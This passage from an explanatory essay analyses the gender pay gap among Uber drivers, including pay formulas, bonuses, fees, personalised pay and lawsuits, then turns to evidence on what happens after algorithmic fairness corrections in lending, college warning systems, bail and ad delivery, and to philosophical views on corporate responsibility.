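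Riders' ratings still can't be the main source of the difference in speed, because men also drive faster in private life. In the national household travel survey, men drove about 8 percent faster than women even when the economists compared people using the same vehicle on the same day. Wider disapproval of aggressive women could contribute to that difference, but Uber's riders could not have caused it. A London driver also told Wright that a passenger had pressed her to drive faster than the speed limit, and she believed he was trying to intimidate her because she was a woman and wore a hijab.

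The chapter also suggests that faster driving is worse service. If men save time by taking risks, they endanger passengers and other road users, and Uber disadvantages women by ignoring the difference in quality. Ratings are a poor test of this, because riders may enjoy arriving early without noticing a slightly higher risk of a crash.

Cook and colleagues use car insurance premiums as indirect evidence on accidents. Men and women pay similar premiums from about age 26, and only about 15 percent of the Chicago drivers were younger. The economists infer that dangerous driving costs about the same for men and women above that age. But these premiums cover ordinary driving, not Uber trips, and men still have higher rates of fatal accidents.

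Much of the answer depends on how men achieve higher speeds. The study's measure of speed doesn't distinguish a driver who takes a clear highway from one who speeds through a residential area and endangers people nearby. Location data from drivers' phones, matched to speed limits and crash records, could distinguish the two.

That measurement would also help decide whether rewarding speed is indirect discrimination. Unlike the diploma in *Griggs*, speed is relevant to the job, because a driver who safely finishes a trip sooner can serve more passengers. If men's advantage comes mainly from faster routes, Uber has a good reason to pay for it. But if it comes mainly from dangerous driving, Uber doesn't have that reason, and women are earning less because they drive more safely.

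## How much of the gap the platform's own rules create

Even if men's extra speed were perfectly safe, Uber's rates would determine how much more they earned from it. The pay formula did not use gender, but it rewarded speed, knowledge of the city and willingness to work near bars. Another formula that did not use gender could have rewarded each of these by a different amount. Uber's rule was neutral in that a man and a woman who drove identically earned the same, but the size of the gap between men and women who drove differently depended on rates that Uber chose.

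### The price of speed

For each minute that the average Chicago man saved on a trip, he lost about 21 cents in per-minute pay but gained time worth about 44 cents, a net gain of 23 cents.

A higher per-minute rate would shrink that gain, and at some rate speed would stop paying. Cook and colleagues did not calculate this rate, but it can be worked out from their formula and their Chicago averages. Let p be a driver's average pay per minute of working time and r the per-minute rate. As before, S is the surge factor, t the minutes spent on the trip and k the minutes spent driving to the passenger. A driver who takes 1 percent longer over both drives collects an extra 1 percent of S × r × t. The same driver gives up 1 percent of p × (k + t), because that time is no longer available for other trips. The two amounts cancel when:

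r = p × (k + t) / (S × t)

For men, p is $0.436, k is 1.49, t is 15.47 and S is 1.051, which makes r about $0.45. Women's averages give an r of $0.44. If the published waiting time already includes the drive to the passenger, the men's figure rises to $0.48. All three figures are more than double the actual rate of $0.20.

Raising the per-minute rate alone would not work as well, because it would also raise p. With the other rates unchanged, speed would keep paying until the per-minute rate reached about $0.98. To hold average pay steady, Uber would have to cut the base fare, the mileage rate or both. The table compares two ways of doing this, each of which keeps the average man's pay at $26.14 an hour:

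| | Base fare | Per mile | Per minute | Women's hourly pay | Men's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rates | $1.70 | $0.95 | $0.20 | $25.27 | 3.4% |
| Base fare and mileage cut by the same share | $0.69 | $0.38 | $0.45 | $25.57 | 2.2% |
| Only mileage cut | $1.70 | $0.18 | $0.45 | $25.65 | 1.9% |

Under either alternative, a man who slowed to women's average speed would lose less than a cent an hour, compared with about 40 cents under the actual rates. The first alternative would close 35 percent of the gap and the second 44 percent. The first would close less of it because a lower base fare makes short trips less attractive, and women's trips were shorter. The second pays drivers little for distance, although fuel use and wear on the car increase with every mile.

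If men slowed to women's average speed, their passengers' trips would take 38 seconds longer on average, and the men would complete 2.7 percent fewer trips an hour. Cook and colleagues point out that if Uber paid only by the minute, drivers would earn most by going as slowly as passengers would tolerate. A rate of $0.45 removes that incentive on average but not at every hour. Drivers earn less per minute when requests are scarce, so they would earn more then by dawdling with a passenger in the car, while driving faster would still earn them more when requests are plentiful. Under the actual rates, dawdling would have raised drivers' earnings only if they waited about 40 minutes between trips, and the average wait was eight minutes.

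The slowdown might be small, since the economists found little sign that the reward for speed made drivers go faster. If so, the new rates would narrow the gap with little harm to passengers. But they would also raise pay in congested districts, which experienced drivers already seek out, so men, who have more experience, might regain some of the difference.

The share of the gap that Uber's rules created depends on which alternative they are compared with, because every pay rule determines how much drivers earn for speed. A flat wage for all time online would have eliminated the hourly gap, and by that comparison Uber's rules created all of it. But a flat wage would give drivers little reason to accept trips, so a better comparison is a rule that would have served passengers and the company about as well as Uber's did. A court would face a similar question at the last step of a disparate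 impact case, where the worker can propose a less harmful practice.

### Bonuses and service fees

Cook and colleagues stress that Uber's pay formula did not explicitly reward drivers for long service or long working weeks. Uber's bonuses and fees came closer to doing so.

Male Uber drivers in Chicago received an average of 47 cents per trip in bonuses during their first 100 trips, and 92 cents after about 1,400 trips. Women's bonuses rose from 52 to 88 cents. Applying the pay formula to the averages for each level of experience suggests that a man's hourly pay rose by about 10 percent over this period, and that bonuses account for more than 40 percent of the rise. Some of the increase in bonuses may reflect skill, since drivers can learn how to earn them. But part of the apparent return to experience came from a payment Uber could have designed differently.

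The economists' main results hold when bonuses are excluded, but in San Francisco bonuses accounted for the 1.65 percent gender gap that remained after all the controls. Uber was paying very large weekly bonuses there to drivers who completed slightly more trips than their average over the previous month. The economists found no gender gap in the weekly data among drivers with the same number of trips in the past month and the current week.

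The bonus scheme treated men and women with the same record alike, but it seems to have paid more to people who drove more. Nationally, men completed 31.5 trips a week and women 21.8. The 1.65 points are about a sixth of San Francisco's initial gap of 9.8 percent. Cook and colleagues don't report how large the whole gap would have been without bonuses, so the scheme may account for more than that.

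The 7 percent gap leaves out the effect of Uber's service fee, because the study measures pay before the fee. In September 2015 Uber raised the fee from 20 to 25 percent of a driver's earnings but let existing drivers keep the old rate. Women were more likely to have joined recently, so a larger share of them than of men paid the higher fee.

On $20 of earnings, an early joiner kept $16 and a later one $15. The early joiner took home 6.7 percent more for the same work, a difference about as large as the national gender gap. The effect on average pay depends on early joiners' share of men's driving and of women's driving, which the economists don't report. If that share was ten percentage points higher among men, the gap in take-home pay would be about two-thirds of a percentage point wider than the gap before fees.

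Uber can defend rewarding speed by arguing that faster trips serve more passengers. It can't defend the fee that way, because a passenger gets nothing extra from a driver who signed up in August 2015. Its best defence is that it was honouring the terms on which those drivers joined, but it could have done that for a year or two and then charged everyone the same.

### Matching drivers with passengers

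Drivers' pay also depends on who gets each request. *Ride-share matching algorithms generate income inequality* (Bokányi and Hannák, 2019) simulates a city in which all drivers are equally good and work the same 40-hour week. Cars move along a grid of streets, and each request goes to the nearest free car. The paper measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person earns everything.

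When demand was high, the coefficient fell to 0.01. With few passengers and 25 cars per square kilometre, it reached 0.45, which the researchers compare with income inequality across whole countries. These differences came from luck, since a driver who dropped a passenger far from the centre could be stuck there because cars closer to the next request kept getting the work.

Bokányi and Hannák then simulated a dispatch algorithm that favoured drivers who were close to the passenger and had earned little so far. It made incomes more equal in every city layout they tested without reducing the average. Average income rose in a city where most passengers were travelling outwards, because drivers stranded on the outskirts got more work. The simulation leaves out surge pricing, and its dispatch rules are simpler than a real company's.

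Other researchers have reported much larger losses from equalising drivers' gains. Kang, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Fairness in Ride-Hailing Platform*, built an algorithm that forecasts requests and assigns trips to even out drivers' gains over a week. It maximises drivers' total gain minus a penalty for the variance in gains between drivers. A driver's gain from a trip is its length minus the distance driven to reach the passenger.

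The algorithm, which penalizes inequality between drivers' gains, was tested on records of taxi trips in Manhattan. Compared with the best earlier method, it raised the total gain by 12 percent and lowered the standard deviation of drivers' gains from 7.4 to 6.1 percent of the average. Without the penalty, the standard deviation was about 47 percent of the average, but the total gain was about 23 times as large, so the average driver was far better off. A loss that large suggests that the penalty was too heavy or the test too artificial to guide a real company. The totals and averages imply that the test involved only 20 drivers.

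Neither of these papers deals with gender. The drivers in Bokányi and Hannák's simulation are identical, and the researchers accept that luck would even out over time in their model. Luck alone therefore can't explain a lasting gap between groups as large as Uber's male and female drivers. Kang and colleagues cite the Uber study for their claim that matching algorithms often lead to disparities by gender, but the study gives little support for this. Men and women in Chicago waited equally long for a request, and the small difference in distance to the passenger explains only about 6 percent of the gap.

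Fair matching could still shift earnings towards women, though not for the reason its designers give. Women drove 13 hours a week and men 18, so an algorithm that equalised weekly earnings would have to give women work that paid more per hour. Men who worked longer for the same weekly total could reasonably object.

### From published rates to personalised pay

The calculation for speed was possible because Uber published its rates. In Britain and several other European countries, the company has since replaced them with personalised pay, which an algorithm sets separately for each worker or trip. The first step came in 2020, when Uber began to fix prices before each trip, according to *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, a web page by Worker Info Exchange International, a campaign group that is suing the company. The group says Uber made its own cut variable in Britain in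 2022.

Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, date the start of variable cuts in London slightly later, to early 2023. Since then, the passenger's price and the driver's pay have varied independently. Both depend on where and when the trip takes place, the chance that the driver or passenger will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

The legal scholar Veena Dubal objects to this kind of pay in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, a 2023 law review article based on years of research among drivers. Dubal argues that companies pay workers different amounts for broadly similar work, using detailed data about them and formulas that keep changing. Workers can't predict what they will earn in an hour, and many of the drivers Dubal spoke to compared the job to gambling. Dubal thinks this breaks with the norm of equal pay for equal work,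 and wants a legal ban that workers can't sign away.

"Discrimination" here means something close to what economists call "price discrimination", where a seller charges each customer the most that customer will pay. It doesn't require unequal treatment by race or gender, but it could lead to it. Suppose an algorithm learns that some drivers accept $9 for a trip that others refuse below $10, and starts offering those drivers $9. If women accept low offers more often, perhaps because they can work only during school hours, they will earn less for the same trip. The algorithm would need only a record of accepted offers, not data on gender.

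With personalised offers, women could drive exactly as men do and still earn less. That would differ from the gap in Chicago, where men and women earned about the same once speed, experience, place and time were equal. Whether Uber's offers depend on a driver's past behaviour is disputed, and the company's secrecy makes this hard for outsiders to check.

### What outside audits have found

Binns and colleagues got around some of that secrecy with data protection law, which lets people in Britain and the European Union demand a copy of the data a company holds on them. They analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers between 2016 and 2024. The drivers were volunteers who had signed up with the researchers' partner, Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, so people with grievances against Uber may be overrepresented.

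Average hourly pay fell after the change, by an amount that depends on whether waiting time counts as work. Pay fell 14 percent after inflation, from £22.20 to £19.06, if waiting time counts, as a British employment tribunal held it should. It fell only 3 percent, from £37.01 to £35.91, if waiting time is excluded, as Uber prefers. Most of the loss therefore came from longer unpaid waits. Of the 114 drivers with records for the full year before and after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

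Uber's average cut stayed at 25 percent, as the company had claimed, but that average doesn't show most of what changed for drivers. The median cut rose to 29 percent, and on some trips the company kept more than half the fare. It took its largest cuts from expensive trips and lost money on others.

Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't show that the new pay system caused the fall in earnings. Passenger demand and the number of drivers were changing at the same time, and drivers complained that many new recruits were competing for the same trips.

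Experience accounted for 36 percent of the gender gap in Chicago, so it matters whether drivers' old knowledge still helps them. To find out, Binns and colleagues trained models to predict the pay for a trip and tested them on later years. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score below 0 is worse than guessing the average every time. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022, but one trained on trips from 2022 scored minus 54 on trips from 2023. They conclude that drivers' knowledge of what trips pay may have become useless. If so, men with years of practice would have lost an advantage, and the gender gap might have narrowed.

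Their full results are less clear. Models trained on any single year from 2018 to 2022 scored below zero on trips from 2023, but one trained on 2017 scored 0.79. The models trained on 2017 and on 2019 both scored 0.83 on trips from 2024, so some old patterns still predicted pay well. The researchers found no clear difference in years of experience between drivers whose pay rose and those whose pay fell.

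Women made up 4 percent of the sample, or about ten drivers, which is close to their share of London's private hire drivers (about 3 percent). But ten women are too few for a reliable comparison with men, and none of the study's four research questions concerned gender.

### The European lawsuit

Drivers are also trying to force disclosure through the courts. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that drivers have a right to know the logic behind several automated decisions, including those that allocate rides and calculate prices. The court ordered Uber to explain how it uses drivers' data and profiles in dynamic pay, according to a Worker Info Exchange statement quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a summary by the EU's agency for working conditions, reports that the court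 rejected trade secrets as a reason for withholding this information. That October, in a case about drivers dismissed by an algorithm, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply.

A larger case began in September 2026, when Worker Info Exchange International filed a claim in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven countries, including Britain, France and Germany, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (2026). The group alleges that Uber sets pay and allocates work through automated decisions that breach Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. It also objects to Uber's use of drivers' data to develop AI systems and to transfers of that data outside the EU. It wants compensation and an order to stop the practices.

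The consultancy Oxera, commissioned by the group, estimated average losses of £5,300 a year for affected British drivers since 2021 and €7,500 for Dutch drivers since 2022. These figures come from one side in a case that no court has decided. Uber has "categorically rejected the allegations", according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026).

The claim concerns data protection, not sex discrimination, so the drivers could win without anyone learning whether women earn less than men for the same trip. But if the court made Uber disclose which data affect each offer, researchers would have a much better idea of which data to examine for a possible cause of a pay gap.

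### What happened when drivers could see the split

In February 2024 Lyft, Uber's main American rival, guaranteed drivers at least 70 percent of what their passengers paid each week, after taxes and other outside charges. It also began telling drivers what each passenger had paid and how much Lyft had kept. Lyft introduced the new terms in some markets three months before others, so researchers could compare drivers who had them with similar drivers who didn't yet.

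Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026), in *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, made that comparison using Lyft data on 47 million rides in and around Los Angeles. Depending on the method, drivers worked between 8.6 and 33.3 percent more hours a week for Lyft under the new terms. They also earned more per hour and per trip. The guarantee and the disclosure began at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the disclosure achieved by itself.

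The data Li and colleagues describe do not include drivers' gender, and their other results have mixed implications for women. The increase in hours was 26 percent larger for full-time drivers than for part-time ones, which would favour men if men at Lyft drive longer weeks. But the effects were strongest among drivers who had been earning less, which might favour women.

Neither these studies nor Oxera's estimates, as TaxiPoint reports them, measure a gender gap under personalised pay. The best evidence on men's and women's earnings at Uber still comes from a pay system the company has abandoned.

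Uber and Lyft could measure the gap from their own records. Cook and colleagues describe a system in which a request that one driver declines goes to another driver nearby. If that still happens, the companies' logs will contain many cases in which a man and a woman were offered the same trip within a minute or so. Researchers could compare the pay in those offers, allowing for each driver's distance from the passenger and any change in demand. If women were consistently offered less, differences in speed or in where women choose to drive could not explain it. The test would miss any bias in who receives the best requests first, so researchers would need to check the order of the offers separately.

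## What happens after a model is corrected

If Uber found that its algorithm offered women less for the same trip, it could correct the offers quickly. Whether women then earned more would depend on how drivers, passengers and the company responded. Most tests of model-level interventions only check whether the corrected model meets a fairness criterion on old records. Fewer studies examine what happens to people afterwards, and whether changing something outside the model would help them more.

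### How equal approval rates can lower credit scores

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) sets out a theory of what happens after a lending model is corrected. The theory starts from the fact that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. The bank's decisions therefore change the scores it will see when the same people apply again, creating a feedback loop.

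Suppose repaying adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting removes 150. For a borrower whose probability of repaying is p, the expected change is:

75p − 150(1 − p)

A loan leaves the borrower's score unchanged on average when p, the probability of repayment, is two-thirds. The bank in the earlier examples, which loses six units on a default and earns one on a repaid loan, breaks even when p is 86 percent. Between 67 and 86 percent, the bank loses money on average but the borrower's score rises on average. Below 67 percent, the bank still loses money on average, and the borrower's score falls on average too.

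Suppose 1,000 people from a majority group and 100 from a minority group apply. In the majority, 700 have a 95 percent chance of repaying and 300 have a 40 percent chance. In the minority, 20 have a 95 percent chance, 20 have a 75 percent chance and 60 have a 40 percent chance. A bank that maximises profit lends only to the applicants with a 95 percent chance, 700 from the majority and 20 from the minority.

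The majority is ten times as large, so the most profitable way to satisfy demographic parity is to keep lending to 70 percent of the majority and raise the minority's share to 70 percent as well. The bank then has to lend to 30 people who will probably default:

| Loans to the minority | Repaid | Defaulted | Change in the minority's average score | Bank's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (maximum profit) | 19 | 1 | +12.75 | 468 |
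| 40 | 34 | 6 | +16.5 | 453 |
| 70 (parity) | 46 | 24 | −1.5 | 357 |

The majority's average score rises by about 45 points in every row. Parity therefore widens the gap in scores more than maximum profit does, even though 27 more people in the minority get a loan and repay it.

Equal opportunity does worse still in this example. The bank approves 85 percent of the majority's repayers. To approve the same percentage of the minority's repayers, it must make about 78 loans to that group, which lowers the group's average score by about 6 points. With other numbers, the ranking can reverse. Liu and colleagues prove that either criterion can raise a group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged. Maximising profit can't lower the average, as long as a default hurts the bank relatively more than it hurts the borrower.

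One proposal is to choose the number of loans that raises the group's average score the most, within a limit on the bank's lost profit. In this example, that means 40 loans, which cost the bank 15 units of profit, compared with 111 for parity. But the bank would have to know how a loan changes a borrower's prospects, which it can't learn from a record of who repaid.

The result also depends on the bank measuring risk correctly. If the bank underestimates minority applicants' ability to repay, it lends them too little to begin with, and a parity rule is more likely to help. The model covers only one round of lending and assumes that refusing a loan does no harm. If refusals made people worse off, a parity rule would look better than it does here.

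### When fairer lending also pays

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion from almost the same model. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, they prove that a policy that costs the lender money at first can leave it better off once borrowers' scores have changed. Accepting an applicant just below the break-even point costs the lender almost nothing, and an applicant who repays becomes a safer customer for the next loan.

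A simulation of 500,000 applicants used American credit data, with the same gain of 75 points and loss of 150. Fairness meant raising the approval rate of whichever group had the lower one. Lowering the score threshold for Black applicants from about 655 to about 580, while barely changing it for white applicants, improved both the lender's results and Black applicants' approval rate in the next round.

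The gain disappeared when fairness meant equal approval rates. The lender could then also equalize the rates by refusing more white applicants, who made up 88 percent of the sample, and its later results were best if it ignored fairness. The two papers agree more than they seem to. Extra loans to people near the break-even point can help everyone, but a rule requiring two rates to match can push a lender well past that point or make it refuse good customers.

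Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a feedback loop can hide harm. In one simulation, scores could fall after a default but never rise. As the lender accepted more Black applicants, many of them defaulted and their scores dropped. The lender then correctly refused them, and its error rate fell. Anyone monitoring only the model's accuracy would have seen an improvement, even though these borrowers had been harmed.

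### Changing the penalty instead of the threshold

A lender can choose whom to approve, but it may also be possible to change what a missed payment does to a borrower. Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, compare the two using a simulated mortgage market. Each applicant has a probability of paying on time, written π, and the lender approves everyone at or above a threshold β. After each round:

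- an approved borrower who pays on time moves up to π + k
- an approved borrower who pays late moves down to π − ck
- a refused applicant stays at π

Here k is the size of the reward and c is the severity of the penalty relative to it. The probability can't go below 0 or above 1. In the lending example c is 2, because a default takes away twice as many points as a repayment adds.

Zhang and Hosoi state that if one group starts with better chances at every level, and nobody has yet reached 0 or 1, any threshold shared by both groups will preserve or widen the gap. More of the advantaged group qualify, so more of them collect the reward. The proof also requires that loans at the threshold help borrowers on average. With a very low threshold and a heavy penalty, the gap can narrow because more of the advantaged group get loans that harm them. This fits the paper's broader conclusion that changing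 thresholds closes the gap only by making the advantaged group worse off.

If the process runs long enough, everyone ends up either certain to pay or permanently below the threshold. No threshold helps the second group, because refused applicants never get a chance to improve.

The paper then simulates three policies over 20 rounds: changing only the thresholds, reducing the penalty for everyone, and reducing it only for the disadvantaged group. Changing the thresholds usually worked best for a policymaker who cared mostly about equality, because it could equalise the groups by holding the advantaged one back. If the policymaker cared mostly about overall results, reducing the penalty for the disadvantaged group tended to work best, because that group had the most room to improve.

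These recommendations are less secure than the reasoning about thresholds. The published formula for the policymaker's goal uses absolute values, so it counts a fall in a group's prospects as a benefit, just like a rise. The simulations also assume that a given effort reduces the penalty twice as much when directed at one group as when directed at both.

For a more realistic test, the researchers estimated the risk of late payment for people who applied for mortgages in Massachusetts in 2021. The application records included race but not repayment, so the researchers trained a model on 8,867 other loans and used it to predict each applicant's risk without credit scores. When the penalty was smaller than the reward, repayment probabilities for both Black and white applicants approached 1, and the gap closed without any intervention. When the penalty was twice the reward, average repayment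 probabilities after 25 rounds were still about 0.94 for white applicants and 0.90 for Black applicants, even with the best threshold. The researchers chose these penalties, so the simulation doesn't show how large the real penalty is.

In the lending example, if a default lowered a borrower's score by 75 points instead of 150, the 70 loans that parity requires would raise the minority's average score by 16.5 points instead of lowering it by 1.5. But the majority's average would rise by 47 points, so the gap would still widen, though by less than with the 150-point penalty. A smaller penalty might also make borrowers less careful to pay on time, which the simulation leaves out.

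### Six corrections to a college's warning system

Many colleges buy software that predicts which new students are likely to drop out, so that advisers can offer help. The vendor controls the model, and the college can usually adjust only its outputs. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, tested six such adjustments using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario, Canada. They couldn't experiment on the vendor's model, so they built a replica and adjusted only its outputs. The results below come from 42,138 students whose records they held out for testing.

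The replica predicted success for 92 percent of international students and 76 percent of domestic ones. In this setting a favourable prediction has a cost, because a struggling student whom the model expects to succeed never appears on an adviser's list. The table shows four of the six corrections:

| Correction | Domestic students predicted to succeed | International students predicted to succeed | Struggling domestic students missed | Struggling international students missed |
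|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 91.6% | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| One new threshold for everyone | 79.4% | 91.6% | 49.9% | 56.4% |
| Change borderline predictions by group | 71.3% | 92.1% | 38.4% | 58.2% |
| Change predictions that a second model marks as biased | 75.6% | 95.6% | 43.8% | 77.3% |
| Separate thresholds to equalise predictions | 47.0% | 43.6% | 16.4% | 8.7% |

Two corrections widened the gap they were supposed to close. One changed borderline predictions by group, and the other changed predictions that a second model marked as biased. As implemented, both treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one, so they gave international students more favourable predictions, although these students already received them at a higher rate. When the researchers changed borderline predictions in favour of domestic students instead, the gap fell from 16.1 to 8.6 points, but the share of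 struggling domestic students missed rose to 49.9 percent. After the same switch, the correction that used a second model changed no predictions.

Separate thresholds came closest to equal rates and missed far fewer struggling students, but they flagged more than half of all students. The researchers estimate that advisers can handle between 8 and 25 percent. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. This correction might be useful at a college that can afford to hire enough advisers.

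The results for gender show how a fairness score can improve while students lose help. One correction almost eliminated a 3.5-point gap between men and women in the share of successful students the model correctly identified, raising both rates above 99 percent. It did this by predicting success for nearly everyone. The share of struggling students the model missed rose from 56 to 84 percent among women and from 41 to 73 percent among men. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", meaning that the measured gap shrinks while students' burdens stay the same or grow.

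This is strong evidence that a correction can go wrong when nobody checks its assumptions. It is weaker evidence about the vendor software that colleges use, because the replica may make different errors. The study also didn't measure whether an adviser's help keeps anyone in college.

### Judges in Kentucky and housing adverts on Facebook

Once a score is in use, people can respond to it unequally. Since 2011, Kentucky has required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. The default for defendants at low or moderate risk is release without a cash payment, but judges can override it. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that judges did so more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Correcting the score would not have removed this difference, because it arose among people who had received the same rating.

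Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined the same reform's effect on detention. Release rates rose only slightly, and the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. After accounting for differing regional trends, Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention. This is compatible with Albright's result, which concerns the first bail decision rather than who stayed in jail.

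In 2022 Meta settled a case in which the US Justice Department alleged that Meta's system for delivering housing adverts discriminated by race, sex and other traits. In response, Meta built a system that tracks who sees a housing advert and adjusts delivery to bring the audience closer to the mix of people eligible to see it.

Imana and colleagues audited the result from outside by buying adverts (*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, 2025). The correction reduced the differences between groups, but it also raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. They point out that the settlement would allow Meta to meet its targets by showing housing adverts to fewer people in every group, the same levelling down that appears in the mortgage simulation. The audit measured who saw the adverts but did not measure whether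 more people found homes.

### Changing the rating scale and the court summons

Some of the most encouraging results come from changing the procedures around a model. On many platforms, customers' ratings help decide which workers get more jobs. In *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality*, Botelho, Jun and colleagues (2025) studied an American home-services platform that replaced its five-star scale with thumbs up or thumbs down. Franklin reports in *Racial earning gap in gig work eliminated through new rating system* that the data covered 100,759 jobs and 69,971 ratings.

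The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education reports that white workers averaged 4.79 stars under the old scale and other workers 4.72. This small difference accompanied a large pay gap, with non-white workers earning 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned. White workers were also 3.5 percentage points more likely to get a perfect rating. Rice Business, the business school of one of the researchers, says the new scale eliminated the racial disparity for new workers. The result is limited to new workers, perhaps because established workers still had a history of five-star ratings.

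Experiments also support the researchers' explanation, which helps because a before-and-after comparison of ratings could reflect something else that changed at the same time. The Institute for Gender and the Economy reports that people with stronger racist beliefs were less likely to give minority workers poor ratings on the two-point scale than on the five-star one. Telling people to judge only whether the work was good or bad also reduced the bias, even with five stars. A customer who would unfairly take one star off good work may be unwilling to rate it as bad.

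The change worked on the home-services platform because customers' ratings contributed to the gap there. It would probably have done little for women at Uber, where men's and women's average ratings were statistically indistinguishable.

New York City redesigned its summons form for minor offences. People who receive a summons have to appear in court, and a judge can issue a warrant for their arrest if they don't. The old form made the date and place of the hearing easy to overlook. The new one put them at the top and stated the consequences of missing the hearing. In *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (2020), Fishbane, Ouss and Shah found that the new form reduced missed court dates by 13 percent, and that text-message reminders reduced them by 21 percent.

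These reductions are proportional. If 41 of every 100 people missed court, the new form would lower that to about 36, and adding text messages would lower it to about 28 if the two effects combined. The figures are averages over everyone in the study, so they don't show whether the gap between any two groups narrowed. It could have widened if reminders worked best for people with steady jobs and reliable phones.

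### How far the studies can be compared

These studies don't establish that changes around a model work better than changes inside it, because they measured different things. The rating study measured a gap in real earnings, the summons study measured an average, and the college study measured gaps in predictions about past students. The benefits of a lower late-payment penalty appeared only in a simulation. A 13 percent drop in missed court dates can't sensibly be compared with an 8.6-point gap in predicted success. Changes inside a model can also achieve a lot, as they did when researchers had the hospital algorithm predict illness as well as cost.

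The rating scale is hard to place on either side of this distinction, because it changed how customers judged workers but, on a platform that ranks workers by their ratings, it also changed the model's inputs. For both the scale and the hospital correction, researchers had first found where the gap came from. The college's corrections were based on guesses about which group was disadvantaged, and two of those guesses were wrong.

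Changes around a model can also make it inaccurate. If a bail court started sending effective reminders of court dates, a risk score trained on older cases would overestimate how many defendants miss court, and judges who relied on it could jail people who would now appear. The court would have to retrain the model to get the full benefit of the reminders.

A court system could compare the two approaches by randomly assigning some defendants to receive reminders, some to have a judge see a corrected risk score, some to get both and some to get neither. Researchers could then compare detention and missed court dates by race across the four groups. Judges who handle several kinds of case might carry habits from one to another, so assigning whole courtrooms would be safer than assigning individual defendants.

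## Who must act when a company did not start the discrimination

Even when a test shows that a remedy works, someone has to pay for it. Uber did not decide who looks after children in the evening, which neighbourhoods women can afford or how drunk passengers behave, so it could reasonably ask why it should pay to remedy the effects. Philosophers have two main answers, which differ on whether a company must have caused a harm to be responsible for it.

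### Liability and social connection

On the liability view, people and companies are responsible for harm they caused, provided they acted voluntarily and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. Identifying those responsible usually absolves everyone else.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) that basing responsibility on fault doesn't work when no one in particular is at fault. Her main example is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. Sandy can't afford another flat near her job. She finds one further away, but the landlord wants three months' rent in advance, which she can't pay because she has just spent her savings on a car to get to work. The developer, the landlords and the letting agents all acted legally, and most of them treated her decently, but she may still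 become homeless.

Young's alternative is the social connection view. Everyone who takes part in the processes that produce an injustice shares a responsibility to change them, even if they did nothing wrong. This responsibility is forward-looking, and people can meet it only by acting together. How much each person should do depends on their power over the processes, the privilege they get from them, their interest in changing them, and their collective ability, meaning whether they belong to a group that can already act together.

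The two views imply different duties for a ride-hailing company. On the liability view, Uber is responsible for what its own rules added to the pay gap without a good reason, such as the lower service fee for drivers who joined early. It isn't responsible for men driving faster, since they also do so outside work. Harassment falls between these cases. The passenger is the culprit, but a company that knows about a danger and ignores a cheap way to reduce it may be negligent. Uber can hardly claim not to know about the danger. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports, citing the New York Times, that more than 400,000 Uber trips between 2017 and 2022 led to reports of sexual assault or misconduct.

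On the social connection view, Uber has duties even where it did not start the discrimination. It has the most power because it sets pay and assigns trips, and it also takes a cut of every fare. Passengers share responsibility because they benefit from cheap rides. Cities can light streets and fund childcare. Women drivers have the strongest interest in change and know most about what goes wrong, but they have little power unless they organise.

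Young's view differs from Hellman's argument about compounding injustice, which applies only when a decision-maker uses the effects of an earlier wrong against someone. Under Young's view, Uber would still have a responsibility even if its pay formula ignored everything that earlier injustice had affected.

The liability view gives companies that hold all the data a reason not to look for harm, because it makes them answer only for harm they knew about or should have known about. Uber has the records to test whether harassment drives women off the platform, but finding that it does would expose the company to more lawsuits.

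Young's view has the opposite weakness, because a responsibility without blame is easy to ignore. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum makes this objection in the foreword to Young's book, arguing that a person who has a duty to help change an unjust process and does nothing for years is eventually at fault. The objection seems right, and Young could accept it with little change to her view. Uber may not be at fault for harassment that it inherited from the taxi trade, but still be at fault for failing for a decade to find out how much there is.

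It is also hard to say how much Uber owes, because the four considerations don't produce an amount and can conflict. Young accepts that victims share the responsibility because they have the most interest in change, which seems harsh on a woman who drives 13 hours a week around her children's school day. And a company that pays for a remedy alone may lose business to a rival that doesn't. Young would answer that companies should act together, but competitors seldom do so voluntarily. The usual way to make them act is to pass a law that applies to all of them, and a company that breaks that law is liable in the ordinary sense.

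### Neutral rules in American law

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers two kinds of employment discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that harms a protected group disproportionately without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs*, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991.

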